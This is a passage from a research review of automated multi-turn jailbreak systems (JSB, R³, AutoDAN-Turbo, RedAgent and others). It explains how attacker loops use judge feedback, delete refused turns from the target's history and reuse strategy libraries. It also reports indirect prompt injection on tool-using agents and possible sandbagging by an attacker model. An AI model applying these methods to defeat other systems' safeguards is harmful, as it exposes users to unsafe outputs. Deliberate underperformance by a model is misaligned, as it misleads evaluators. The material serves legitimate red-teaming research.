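It runs six search threads in parallel, each with its own strategy and conversation history. If the new score beats the thread's previous best and the reply engages with the request, the thread keeps refining its attempt, working on specificity or completeness, whichever is lower. A reply counts as engaging if the two probabilities in the formula add up to more than 0.5 and one of those two stances is the most likely of the seven. If the score does not improve or the reply does not engage, the thread switches to a strategy it has not tried. A thread that is still stuck after trying every strategy restarts from the best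 conversation found by any thread.

Suppose a thread's best score so far is 0.20. A reply with an engagement probability of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.5 scores 0.35. If its completeness is 0.8, the thread keeps its approach and tries to make the answer more specific. Another reply might have a specificity of 0.9 but an engagement probability of only 0.3, because the target was probably answering a harmless question in great detail. That reply scores 0.27, and the thread switches strategy. Both scores improve on 0.20, so an attacker that saw only the scores would have no reason to treat the replies differently.

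Jev reports where a reply falls short but not why, so the attacker model has to supply the explanation. This reflection is more limited than the notes in Reflexion.

Tan and colleagues compared JSB with PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which stores and reuses strategies. Every method used Mixtral 8x7B as its attacker and had ten queries for each of 100 goals. The researchers scored the results with HarmBench's classifier, which none of the methods used during the search. The open targets were Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Baichuan2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B, all from 2023 and 2024.

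| Method | Five open models, average | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSB | 84.4% | 78% | 66% | 19% |
| TAP | 72.6% | 67% | 62% | 15% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 59.6% | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 39% | 22% | 2% |

Because JSB needs fewer queries, it succeeds more often on a fixed budget. Against the open models, its success rate was 84.4% with ten queries and only 86.8% with 40, so most of its successes came within the first ten queries. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more resistant. JSB's success rate against it rose from 14% with five queries to 31% with 40, compared with 25% for TAP.

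The comparison does not show how much of the lead comes from the richer feedback. JSB also starts its threads on different strategies and restarts stalled ones from the best conversation, and Tan and colleagues did not test those features with an ordinary score. The ten-query budget may also favor JSB, because PAIR and TAP normally use many more queries and the results come from the start of longer searches.

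A test with a weaker attacker, Vicuna-13B, against Qwen2.5 7B gives better evidence that the feedback helps. JSB's success rate fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32% and PAIR's from 57% to 37%. This may be because JSB's judge and fixed rules make decisions that the other methods leave to the attacker model.

### The target as its own critic

The model that resisted an attack may be its best-informed critic. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that use tools in simulated telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding systems. The attacks were either direct requests for misuse or indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads during a harmless task. An attack counted as successful only if the agent changed the simulated system in the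 forbidden way, so the result did not depend on a judge's reading of a reply.

The study separates the critic, which explains the failure, from the proposer, which writes the next attack. Either role can run in the target's own session, which still contains everything the target saw and did, or in an outside session. Within each comparison, the target, critic and proposer were the same model, so only its context differed. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Pro in one agent framework (the software that connects a model to its tools) and GPT-5.1 in two, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenClaw.

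| Critic | Proposer | All attacks | Direct misuse | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside session | Outside session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target's session | Outside session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

Moving the criticism into the target's session raised success by 5.9 points, with a larger gain for indirect injections. An agent can fail to carry out a planted instruction because it noticed the trick, because a tool returned an error, or because it never opened the file. An outside critic may not be able to tell from the transcript it receives which of these happened.

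The target's reasoning was especially useful. When Kang and colleagues removed it from the session before asking for the criticism, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 42% to 25% for direct attacks and from 31% to 17% for indirect ones. Such criticism requires access to the target's session after the attack, so it suits developers testing their own agents better than it suits outsiders.

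When the session that diagnosed the failure was also asked to write the next attack, success fell by 17 points. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%, and for GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw it rose from almost zero to 84.0%. Explaining a past failure looks harmless, but writing a better attack means openly working toward the harmful objective, in a session that also contains the target's safety constraints. GPT-5.1 had been willing to write attacks in a separate session, so its refusals depended on the context and not just on its training.

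Refusals account for only part of the drop. GPT-5.1 in the OpenAI framework refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet its success with direct attacks fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues consider this consistent with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, but do not claim to know the model's motive. A more ordinary possible explanation is that an outside attacker works better because its context is devoted to the search and includes earlier attempts.

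In a smaller test with GPT-5.5, performance was again best when the target was the critic and the proposer was an outside session. However, the target doing both jobs beat outside sessions doing both in three of four settings, the reverse of the main result. The drop in performance when the target proposes therefore varies between models, and may be small for some.

These results complicate robustness measurements that use a safety-trained model as the attacker. GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw would appear to resist direct attacks 13.8% of the time with an outside proposer and 43.3% of the time when it wrote the attacks itself. The higher figure reflects a less effective attacker, since the target is equally vulnerable in both cases.

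In tests for *ATTCK-R*, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to act as the attacker in a way that stopped the program. These refusals are easy to count, but at other times the model held long conversations with the target without ever attempting a jailbreak. In a log, such a conversation looks as if the target resisted attacks for many turns. A low attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how often the attacker actually attempted a jailbreak.

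### Whether the diagnosis has to be true

Reflection may not need to identify the real cause of a failure to be useful. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this outside jailbreaking, by improving prompts for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In some runs they gave the model wrong answers to compare its work with, so that it diagnosed errors that did not exist. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks. The main comparisons had 30 runs per setting, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

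In one case, a false diagnosis helped. A critic marked an answer to a logic puzzle wrong and supplied a definite solution, although part of the puzzle had no definite answer. The optimizer concluded that such puzzles always have a definite answer and added this rule to the prompt. The rule was false, but accuracy improved because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. Melcer and colleagues think that most of the benefit comes from general advice, such as working step by step, and that diagnosing particular errors matters much less.

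False feedback did far more damage in jailbreaking. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a defense that rewords the target's replies to look more harmful to the attacker's judge without changing their meaning. Across five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o, average success fell from 58.3% to 8.6%. Some of the drop occurred because the attack stopped when the judge gave a harmless reply full marks. But when they made X-Teaming continue after full marks, its success still fell from 73.0% to 30.8%. A version of the defense that made replies look less harmful reduced it to 34.8%.

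The two studies are compatible if false scores do more harm than false explanations. A jailbreak loop uses the score to inform the diagnosis, but also to decide when to stop, when to advance and which prompt to keep. Melcer and colleagues found a hint of this on arithmetic, where accuracy fell in one setting when wrong answers also determined which prompts survived. This evidence is weak because it comes from five runs.

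Gong and colleagues suggest that X-Teaming held up best because TextGrad turns each score into broader written criticism, which partly reduces the effect of the error. X-Teaming had the highest remaining success rate, 17.0%, but it also started from a high rate. It kept 23% of its original successes, compared with 21% for Foot-in-the-Door, an attack that updates its prompts more simply, so the advantage of written criticism is doubtful.

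Few studies directly test reflection in attacks. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) compared simulated attacks on a computer network with and without Reflexion. With one planning model, the attack succeeded in 200 of 200 episodes without reflection and 199 with it. With another, it succeeded in 188 without reflection and 182 with it. The first model's perfect score without reflection left no room for improvement, and the task was not jailbreaking, but neither result suggests that reflection reliably helps.

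A system can limit the damage from wrong diagnoses by testing the attack methods that result from them. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) pools failures from the same risk category before diagnosing them, so that it does not overreact to one bad attempt. It then revises an attack method and keeps the new version only if it succeeds on at least one goal that the system had previously failed to achieve. The result of this test depends on whether the revised method works, regardless of whether the diagnosis was correct, and the system still needs a judge to recognize success.

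### Partial replies and lost goals

A judge that accepts a partial reply as a success ends the attack before reflection can improve it. Shinn and colleagues found the same problem in programming. On one set of problems, 16% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and their Reflexion method scored 77%, below the 80% GPT-4 achieved without it. On another set, where about 1% of the passing solutions were wrong, Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%. Mistaking a success for a failure is less serious, because the agent can reread its work and decide to leave it alone.

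Tan and colleagues' results show a similar problem in jailbreaking. When JSB stopped at a score of 0.5, it succeeded on 83.2% of goals against the open models, with an average of 6.7 queries. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increased success to 90.6% and the average to 13.0 queries. At the lower threshold, JSB had therefore stopped at some replies that HarmBench's classifier rejected, when further queries could have produced replies it accepted. A threshold of 0.9 did not increase success further and used an average of 22.3 queries.

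Judges are least reliable on borderline replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. Another automated judge had already flagged all the replies as harmful, so the result applies to the replies on which an attack loop is likely to stop, not to obvious refusals. The human labelers marked a reply as harmless if it seemed to engage but avoided the substance, and as harmful if it gave some relevant information with heavy caveats. The distinction is fine, and judges err in different directions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that a dedicated classifier flagged too much, while three language models missed many real successes.

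Repeated reflection can also cause an attack to drift from its goal. If each diagnosis attributes the refusal to the prompt's wording, each revision may soften the request until the target complies with something harmless. TAP succeeds less often without its off-topic filter, which gives some idea of how much drift can weaken an attack. *CoP* (2025) checks how similar each prompt is to the original request and restarts the whole search if the similarity falls too low.

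Similarity between prompts is an imperfect test, however, because a jailbreak is supposed to present the request differently. *SEMA* (2026), which trains an attacker by rewarding successful conversations, measures how well the target's final answer matches the original intent, along with how harmful and detailed it is. This allows the prompt's wording to change as long as the answer still serves the goal. JSB also measures relevance but only passes the result to the attacker model. Relevance affects neither the score nor the decision to switch strategy, so JSB depends on its stance categories to detect answers that don't address the original request.

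## What an attacker remembers of refusals within one attempt

A diagnosis of a failed prompt helps only if the attacker can use it to write the next one. In PAIR this is simple, because the attacker keeps every failed prompt and the target sees each new prompt without the earlier ones. A multi-turn attack has two records to manage. One is the conversation, including any refusals, which the target processes before each reply. The other is the attacker's *within-attempt memory*, which is whatever it keeps about earlier turns while it pursues one goal. Some attacks deliberately make the two records differ.

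### Transcripts, windows and summaries

The simplest memory is the full transcript, which X-Teaming's attacker uses. It loses nothing, but it grows with every turn, and the attacker has to work out which earlier replies still matter.

A sliding window keeps only the latest turns. In the recorded sessions of *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents that operate control rooms, the attacker had a window of one turn. It wrote each message from a summary of the situation after its previous message.

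A compact summary, which ATTCK-R's planning module uses, covers the whole attempt but stays about the same length because a model rewrites it after each turn. If the target refuses strategy A on the second turn, a full transcript still contains the refusal when the attacker writes its eighth message, but a window of the last three turns does not. A summary contains it only if every rewrite since then has kept it.

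Some systems mix these forms. The automated version of Crescendo, for example, gives its attacker the latest reply in full but only summaries of the earlier ones.

An attacker does better with some memory than with none. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, compared with none of 36 when it could not.

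It is harder to say how much of a long conversation matters. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, took successful attacks and sent only the last k messages to the target in a new conversation, where it wrote fresh replies. They call the smallest k that regains the original score the effective horizon:

H = min { k : score after replaying the last k messages ≥ original score − ε },

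where ε is the largest drop in score that they allow. If a five-turn attack has H = 2, the target did not need to see the first three messages. In 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming on Llama 3.3 70B, the horizon averaged 51% of the attack's length.

The experiment measures what the target has to have seen, so it doesn't show that the attacker could have managed with half the memory. As Wei and colleagues point out, the attacker may have needed the early turns to discover the later messages.

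### Removing refusals from the target's view

Backtracking is possible because the program that calls a chat model usually sends the whole conversation with each request, so an attacker can leave out a refused exchange. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to editing or regenerating a question in ChatGPT. A service that kept its own record of refused exchanges could prevent backtracking.

Attacks delete refusals because a refusal may encourage more refusals. *GRAF* (2025) makes this argument about both refusals and safety warnings. Its attack drops an exchange if the target still refuses after a rewording. It also removes warnings from the replies it keeps, so the target's history contains text that the target did not write. This goes further than ordinary backtracking, which only deletes.

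An attacker sometimes needs to keep a refusal in the conversation. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) divides an attack into five stages. If a turn scores close to zero and fails the aim of its stage, the system deletes it from the target's view and bans the technique for the rest of the conversation. The ban records that the technique failed but not why. The first two stages are exempt. One of them tries to get a clear refusal for the next stage to refer back to, so that refusal has to stay in view.

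Dou and Yang's results suggest that backtracking helps most with goals that targets tend to refuse. Of the 47 goals that X-Teaming achieved only with their auditor, which could backtrack, 34 concerned illegal activity, chemical and biological harm, or cybercrime. The original X-Teaming did better on misinformation, scoring 85.3% to 76.5%. However, the auditor may also have helped in other ways.

Wei and colleagues tested deletion more directly and on newer targets, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker (a later name for ActorAttack) for five turns on 159 HarmBench goals. They then continued each failed attack for five more turns from one of three starting points. The table shows how many percentage points the extra turns added to the success rate, averaged over six targets.

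| Starting point for the extra turns | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| The whole failed conversation | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| The highest-scoring turn, with everything before it | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| The highest-scoring turn, with only the messages needed to regain its score | 17.4 | 19.2 |

Going back to the best turn added less than two points to X-Teaming's gain and nothing to ActorBreaker's. Also removing unneeded early messages helped more. But finding the shorter history requires sending more messages to the target, and each replay produces new replies, so part of this gain may come from extra attempts.

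Allowing more retries does not always help. In *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Crescendo succeeded on 79.3% of goals against GPT-4o with up to three retries per turn and ten messages in total, but on only 74.2% with up to ten retries and 50 messages. Deleting a failed turn lets the attacker try again from the same point in the conversation, but the attacker still needs a better message.

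### How R³ separates the two memories

R³ ("reject, remember, retry") deletes failed turns from the target's history but keeps a record of them for the attacker, including the reason for the refusal. Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this *asymmetric memory* in *Reject, Remember, Retry*. The system has an attacker, a target, a judge and a state keeper, a model that maintains a summary.

1. The attacker writes a message from the goal, the current summary and the turn number. It does not see the transcript.
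2. The target replies to the message and whatever remains of the earlier conversation.
3. The judge gives the reply a risk score from 0 to 100, decides whether it accomplishes the goal, and explains its verdict. A success ends the run.
4. If the score beats the best so far, the exchange stays in the conversation. Otherwise, the system deletes it.
5. In both cases, the state keeper updates the summary with what the attacker tried, what happened and the judge's explanation.

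The summary has fixed headings for progress, refusals and their reasons, approaches that worked or stalled, and directions that remain open. A run can keep ten turns and delete ten more, so the attacker sends at most 20 messages. After ten deletions, the system keeps every further turn regardless of score.

Suppose strategy A scores 20 and stays in the conversation. Strategy B gets a refusal and scores 5, so the system deletes the exchange, and the state keeper records what the target objected to. Strategy C avoids the objection and scores 35. The target's conversation history now contains A and C, while the attacker's notes also cover B.

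Russinovich and colleagues, who developed Crescendo, write that its attacker keeps a refused question, marked as refused. A basic form of asymmetric memory therefore existed in 2024. Novikova and colleagues describe Crescendo differently when they contrast it with R³, saying that it removes the question from the attacker's view as well as the target's. R³ adds the judge's explanation of the failure. It also deletes any turn that does not raise the score, even if the target cooperated fully.

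### Tests of R³

Novikova and colleagues tested R³ on 90 goals from HarmBench and 15 from the Crescendo study. The six targets were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3. The researchers compared R³ with Crescendo, ActorAttack and GOAT, whose attacker chooses from a set of known techniques at each turn. Each method could send up to 20 messages per run, including any it later deleted. They ran every method with two attacker models, Mistral Small and Mistral Large, both from February 2024. In R³, the attacker model also served as the state keeper.

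The table gives ASR@5 on the HarmBench goals, with up to 100 messages per goal.

| Target | Best rival with the large attacker | R³ with the small attacker | R³ with the large attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 36.7% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2% | 36.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 13.3% | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.3% | 17.8% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.2% | 13.3% | 21.1% |
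| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

On GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, a single run of R³ succeeded more often than five runs of any rival.

However, the rivals' results are suspiciously low. Crescendo with the large attacker succeeded on only 4.4% of the HarmBench goals against GPT-4o in one run and 6.7% in five runs. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o with half as many messages, it succeeded on 67.3% of goals, even though three judges had to agree. The two studies used different attackers, judges and selections of goals, but the gap is very large.

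One possible reason is that the original Crescendo gives its attacker examples of successful attacks, while the instructions that Novikova and colleagues published for their version contain none. Their version may also have lacked the memory of refused questions, if it followed their description of the method. It did worse with the large attacker than with the small one on all six HarmBench targets, which may point to a problem with the set-up. R³'s lead over these rivals is therefore weak evidence that its memory helps.

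### What each ablation isolates

The ablation is better evidence because it compares versions of the same system. Novikova and colleagues tested four versions with the large attacker and averaged ASR@5 over HarmBench with GPT-4o and the Crescendo goals with Llama 3 8B.

| Version | Failed turns deleted from the target's view? | What the attacker works from | ASR@5 | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
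| Full R³ | Yes | Summary, including failed turns | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Explanations, no summary | Yes | Remaining conversation and the judge's explanation of each rejection | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Backtracking, no memory | Yes | Remaining conversation only | 36.1% | 7,570 |
| No backtracking | No | Summary, including failed turns | 35.6% | 6,201 |

The two middle versions differ only in whether the attacker learns why a turn failed. Learning this added 12.2 points. Both versions could retry equally often, so repeated sampling alone does not easily explain the gap. Without the explanations, the attacker sees only what the target sees, and may try a rejected idea again because nothing shows that the idea had already failed.

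Adding a compressed summary to the version that already had explanations raised success by 2.8 points and reduced token use by 3%. The 20% token saving that Novikova and colleagues emphasize is relative to the version with no memory. Most of the benefit evidently comes from telling the attacker why it failed, and a sentence or two from the judge works nearly as well as a carefully maintained summary.

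Removing backtracking keeps the attacker's summary but lets the target see every failed turn. Success fell by 15.5 points, the same drop as removing memory caused. The paper's abstract attributes most of the gains to remembering rejected turns, but the attacker in this version remembered them and still did badly, so memory seems to help only if the target can't see the failed turns. Novikova and colleagues did not test a version with neither feature, so the ablation can't show whether either one helps alone.

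The results also come from a small number of goals. The average gives both pairings equal weight, so each of the 15 Crescendo goals is worth 3.3 points and each HarmBench goal about 0.6. The summary's 2.8-point advantage could come from succeeding on one more Crescendo goal and one fewer HarmBench goal. The larger gaps are more convincing, but even a 15-point drop could come from failing on four more Crescendo goals and three more HarmBench goals.

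### Why runs stall at high scores

R³'s rule for accepting turns is meant to make the risk score climb steadily, but in practice it seldom does. The system rejected about half of all turns, and only 15–21% of rejections led directly to an accepted turn. The rejection rate partly reflects the budget, since a run that uses all 20 messages without success always keeps ten turns and deletes ten. Between 68% and 94% of runs with more than one turn used up their deletions. After that, every new refusal stays in the target's conversation history, and R³ works like the version without backtracking.

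The rule assumes that a higher score means the attack is closer to success. To check this, Novikova and colleagues grouped turns by score and calculated how often the run succeeded on a later turn. On HarmBench, later success was two to five times as likely once the score had passed 20, but further increases in score raised that likelihood little. In most combinations of benchmark and target, runs that had reached 80 to 100 without succeeding were less likely than average to succeed later.

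They also measured how well the score ranked turns by their chance of later success, using AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The AUC was between 0.59 and 0.70 on HarmBench and about 0.5 on the Crescendo goals. The score is therefore more useful as a threshold for whether the target has started to engage with the request than as a measure of how much further the attack has to go.

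This causes trouble when a turn has to beat the best score so far. Suppose strategy A gets a reply that scores 85 but does not accomplish the goal. The attacker then tries strategy B, whose first reply scores 45. Under the threshold reading, 45 is about as promising as 85, but the system deletes the exchange and every later one that scores 85 or less, until it has used up its allowed deletions. The rule therefore blocks intermediate steps that might lead to the goal, although a reply that accomplishes the goal still ends the run whatever its score.

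Runs that scored 80–100 without succeeding went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs whose best score was 40–60. The acceptance rule may not be the only reason. Both groups used nearly all their remaining budget without improving their best score, so the middle group was also stuck, yet it succeeded about twice as often. A reply can also score 85 because it contains harmful material irrelevant to the attacker's goal, and such a conversation may be unable to succeed under any acceptance rule.

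Novikova and colleagues suggest either deleting a turn only if its score falls back into the lowest range or lowering the score to beat once a run reaches the top range, but they have tested neither change. The same issue could affect the version of X-Teaming that Zhang and colleagues tested, which moves on only when a reply beats the best score so far. After a score of 4 out of 5, only a complete success lets it move on, and the system allows just three retries per turn.

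### Memory or a larger attacker

Novikova and colleagues conclude that the information an attacker works from matters more than the attacker's size. They rely mainly on comparisons between R³ with the small attacker and rival methods with the large one. On the HarmBench goals, R³ beat the rivals on all six targets, though by only one goal on Claude 3 Haiku. On the Crescendo goals, it beat the best rival on three targets, tied on one and lost on two. But R³ differs from its rivals in its instructions and acceptance rule as well as its memory, and the rivals may have been weaker than they should have been.

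The two pairings in R³'s ablation allow a fairer comparison. With full memory, the small attacker's average ASR@5 was 35.0%. The large attacker scored 36.1% without memory and 51.1% with it. On these goals, memory and size therefore helped about equally, and the best result needed both. With R³'s memory unchanged, the large attacker did better than the small one in nine of the 12 combinations of target and benchmark, worse in two and the same in one. Its average advantage was 18 points on the Crescendo goals and 4 on HarmBench.

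The size comparison also covers only two models, which one company released in the same month. A stronger attacker might need the summary less, because it could infer from the transcript what a weaker one has to be told, or it might make better use of the summary. The targets are no newer than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results also provide little evidence about how much memory helps against current models.

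A single judge, CompassJudge-32B, supplied the explanations that the attacker learned from and also decided whether the attack had succeeded, so R³ could have learned to satisfy this judge in particular. The judge's verdict can also conflict with its score, as in one published example where it marked an attack with a risk score of 35 as a success. All methods used the same judge, but Crescendo's attacker did not receive such detailed explanations from it. Novikova and colleagues caution that their absolute success rates are specific to this judge.

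The summary can also drift from the goal. In a failed attack on GPT-4o, the goal was to obtain extremist propaganda, but by the tenth turn the attacker was asking for help celebrating a Swedish folk instrument. Every published turn had a risk score of 0. R³ keeps a second turn that scores 0 only after using all ten deletions, so the attacker had already made ten failed attempts that are missing from the published conversation. The attacker's second visible message refers to an earlier discussion of food and music that the target had no record of, presumably because it was in the deleted exchanges.

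The attacker drifted even though it received the original goal at every turn. The summary had recorded the harmless topic as the productive direction because the target was willing to discuss it. A sample summary from another run has the same fault. The goal was a phishing email, but the summary gives the user's intent as studying genuine bank emails and recommends continuing with that. Novikova and colleagues propose adding an explicit measure of distance from the goal, which would let the state keeper distinguish a cooperative reply from a useful one.

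## Strategy libraries that carry experience to new goals and models

The attacker uses R³'s summary of refusals for only one run. A *strategy library* keeps strategies across runs, usually with some record of how well each one worked, so an attacker can consult them when it starts on a new goal or target. It is meant to supply the lasting memory that PAIR lacks.

Designers of a strategy library must decide what each entry contains, who or what writes it, how the system retrieves it and when to delete it. An entry can be a short description with an example prompt, a complete plan for a conversation, or just a success rate. The search key affects where a strategy can be reused. Strategies indexed by request help mainly with similar requests, but if the key is the target's reply, the system can reuse them against similar refusals, whatever the request was.

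### How AutoDAN-Turbo builds its library

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts with an empty library and no human-written strategies. It has an attacker, a target, a judge (which the paper calls the scorer) and a summarizer, a model that writes the library's entries. The paper defines a strategy unusually broadly, as any information that raises the judge's score when the attacker adds it to a prompt.

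The library begins with a warm-up:

1. The attacker makes up to 150 attempts at each of 50 requests, with no strategy to follow. The system logs every prompt, reply and score.
2. The system picks two logged attempts at the same request at random. If one scored higher, the summarizer compares the two prompts and describes what the better one did differently.
3. The description becomes an entry with a name, a short definition and the better prompt as an example. The summarizer also sees the existing names and definitions, so that it can avoid duplicates.
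4. The system files the entry under an embedding of the target's reply to the *weaker* prompt, together with the gain in score.

The weaker reply is the lookup key because it describes the situation in which the strategy helped. If strategy A once turned a polite deflection into a useful answer, the system can look up A the next time it receives a similar deflection.

After the warm-up, the system makes five passes over the 400 text goals in HarmBench. It now compares each attempt with the previous one and keeps adding entries to the library. It stops working on a goal when the score exceeds 8.5 or after 150 attempts. It freezes the library for the final test. The system has no rule for removing entries, so poor ones stay in the library.

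This method can misidentify why a prompt scored higher, because two attempts picked at random can differ in many respects and the summarizer has to infer which difference raised the score. The system does not test this inference by changing only that feature of the weaker prompt. However, the entry also contains the full text of the better prompt, so the attacker can imitate what worked even if the definition names the wrong feature.

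### Retrieval by reply and score gain

The attacker's first attempt at a goal uses no strategy, because there is no reply to search with. After each failed attempt, the system embeds the target's latest reply, finds the 2k entries with the most similar keys, and keeps the k entries with the largest score gains. What it tells the attacker depends on the best gain among them:

- **Above 5:** use this strategy alone.
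- **Between 2 and 5:** use the strategies in this range, combining them if that helps.
- **Below 2:** avoid all these strategies and find a different one.

Suppose k is 2 and the library has four entries, A, B, C and D, with gains of 6, 3, 1 and 0.5. All four are candidates, and the system keeps A and B. Because A's gain is above 5, the attacker receives only A. If the library had only B, C and D, the system would keep B and C but recommend only B, since C's gain is below 2. If it had only C and D, the system would tell the attacker to avoid both.

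C and D raised the score when the system recorded them, so "ineffective" is a harsh label. The size of a gain is also a poor guide to the final score. A strategy that took the score from 1 to 4 has the same gain as one that took it from 6 to 9, although only the second passed the threshold for stopping. Because the rule sets no minimum similarity, a small library can return an entry recorded in a quite different situation.

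### AutoDAN-Turbo's results

With Llama 3 70B as attacker and summarizer, AutoDAN-Turbo had an average ASR of 57.7% across eight targets from 2023 and 2024. Rainbow Teaming, which builds and refines prompts with eight fixed strategies, came second with 33.1%. TAP averaged 26.0% and PAIR 22.8%. Liu, Li and colleagues report a relative lead of 74.3% over Rainbow Teaming, which is an absolute difference of 24.6 percentage points.

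AutoDAN-Turbo's attack success rate was highest on GPT-4 Turbo, at 88.5%, and lowest on Llama 2 7B, at 34.3%. Its average StrongREJECT score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for Rainbow Teaming. Even if every failure scored zero, the successes would have averaged at most about 0.43, so many of the replies that HarmBench's classifier labeled as successful were probably vague or unconvincing.

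It failed almost completely on two Claude models. With Gemma 7B as attacker, it succeeded on 3.0% of goals against Claude 2 and 1.6% against Claude 2.1. PAIR scored 4.8% and 2.8%, and unmodified requests scored 2.0% on both. One possible reason is that the system learns only when a score rises, which seldom happens if the target refuses nearly everything. Retrieval also has little information to use when the refusals are all much the same.

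The test goals were the same 400 that the system had already attacked in five passes. This could inflate the results, because the experimenters set every model to give the same output for the same input. The first prompt for a goal would tend to get the same reply as before, so the closest key in the library might come from an earlier attempt at that goal. A second test suggests that the effect was small, since ASR fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

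The library also accepts human-written strategies. Liu, Li and colleagues added seven from published papers, either at the start or after the system had gone 3,000 attempts without finding anything new. Adding them late helped more. ASR against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4% with Llama 3 70B as attacker, and from 73.8% to 81.9% with Gemma 7B. The gain with Gemma is doubtful, because the main results report a higher ASR, 83.8%, against the same target without the added strategies.

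### What the preparation costs

The warm-up can use 50 × 150 = 7,500 messages to the target. The five passes over HarmBench used up to 50,000 more, or 125 per goal. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the total preparation at 60,000 queries, close to the combined maximum of 57,500.

Once the library existed, AutoDAN-Turbo needed an average of 6.7 messages per success, compared with 52.6 for PAIR. At a saving of about 46 messages each time, it would take roughly 1,250 successes to offset the 57,500 messages used to build the library. A developer who tests every new version of a model could reach that number, but a researcher running one benchmark of 400 goals would fall well short.

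The advantage also takes time to appear. After ten messages per goal in the learning stage, with Gemma 7B as attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo had succeeded on 11.3% of goals against Llama 3 70B, only slightly more than the best rival's 10.6%. After 25 messages per goal, the rates were 46.0% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 24.4% for the best rival, and after 125 they were 63.8% and 24.4%. PAIR and TAP did not improve after 25 messages per goal on any target.

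Those flat lines may be misleading. On the Llama 2 models and Gemini Pro, PAIR and TAP level off at the same scores as in the paper's overview of HarmBench results, which differ from the scores in its main comparison. PAIR, for instance, levels off at 35.1% against Gemini Pro but scores 43.0% in the main comparison. It is therefore unclear how much the rival methods' scores would have risen in new runs with the larger budget.

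### RedAgent's Skill Memory

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RedAgent*, built a library that starts with human knowledge. The system uses models in four roles. A profile constructor asks the target about its purpose and writes a goal to suit it, a planner chooses a strategy, an attacker writes the prompt, and an evaluator scores the reply and reflects on it. When the researchers test a fixed set of goals, the system skips the goal-writing step.

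The Skill Memory has two parts. The long-term part contains strategies from research papers and from jailbreaks shared online, along with records of successful attempts. Each record has tags for the goal's category, the question, the prompt, the strategy and the score. The short-term part covers the last few attempts in detail, including the evaluator's advice on what to improve, so it is a form of within-attempt memory.

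After each attempt the planner takes one of five actions:

- **Realign:** return to the original goal if the attack has drifted from it.
- **Change the strategy:** choose or refine a strategy if the current one isn't working.
- **Retry:** send the same prompt again.
- **Rewrite the prompt:** keep the strategy but vary the wording.
- **End:** stop once the reply meets the goal.

Long-term memory helps in deciding when to use the retry action. A single failure might be due to bad luck or a bad strategy, and one transcript is not enough to tell which. If the memory contains several earlier successes with the same strategy, bad luck is more likely, and another try is worthwhile.

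On 50 goals with at most 40 queries each, RedAgent succeeded on 96% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR, with the same attacker model, succeeded on 64% and 38%. To see how much the memory contributed, Xu and colleagues varied the number of long-term entries against GPT-3.5 Turbo only.

| Maximum entries | ASR | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 6.05 |
| 1 | 52% | 4.63 |
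| 10 | 76% | 3.57 |
| 25 | 92% | 4.65 |
| 50 | 72% | 3.53 |

If this test used the same 50 goals, a memory of 25 entries added 16 successes, and doubling its size eliminated ten of them. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the amount of text. RedAgent gives its planner every entry instead of searching for the relevant ones, so a larger memory makes the prompt longer. The planner was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a newer model might handle long prompts better. The size limit also determines when entries are dropped, and Xu and colleagues note that a small memory forces the system to delete useful experience.

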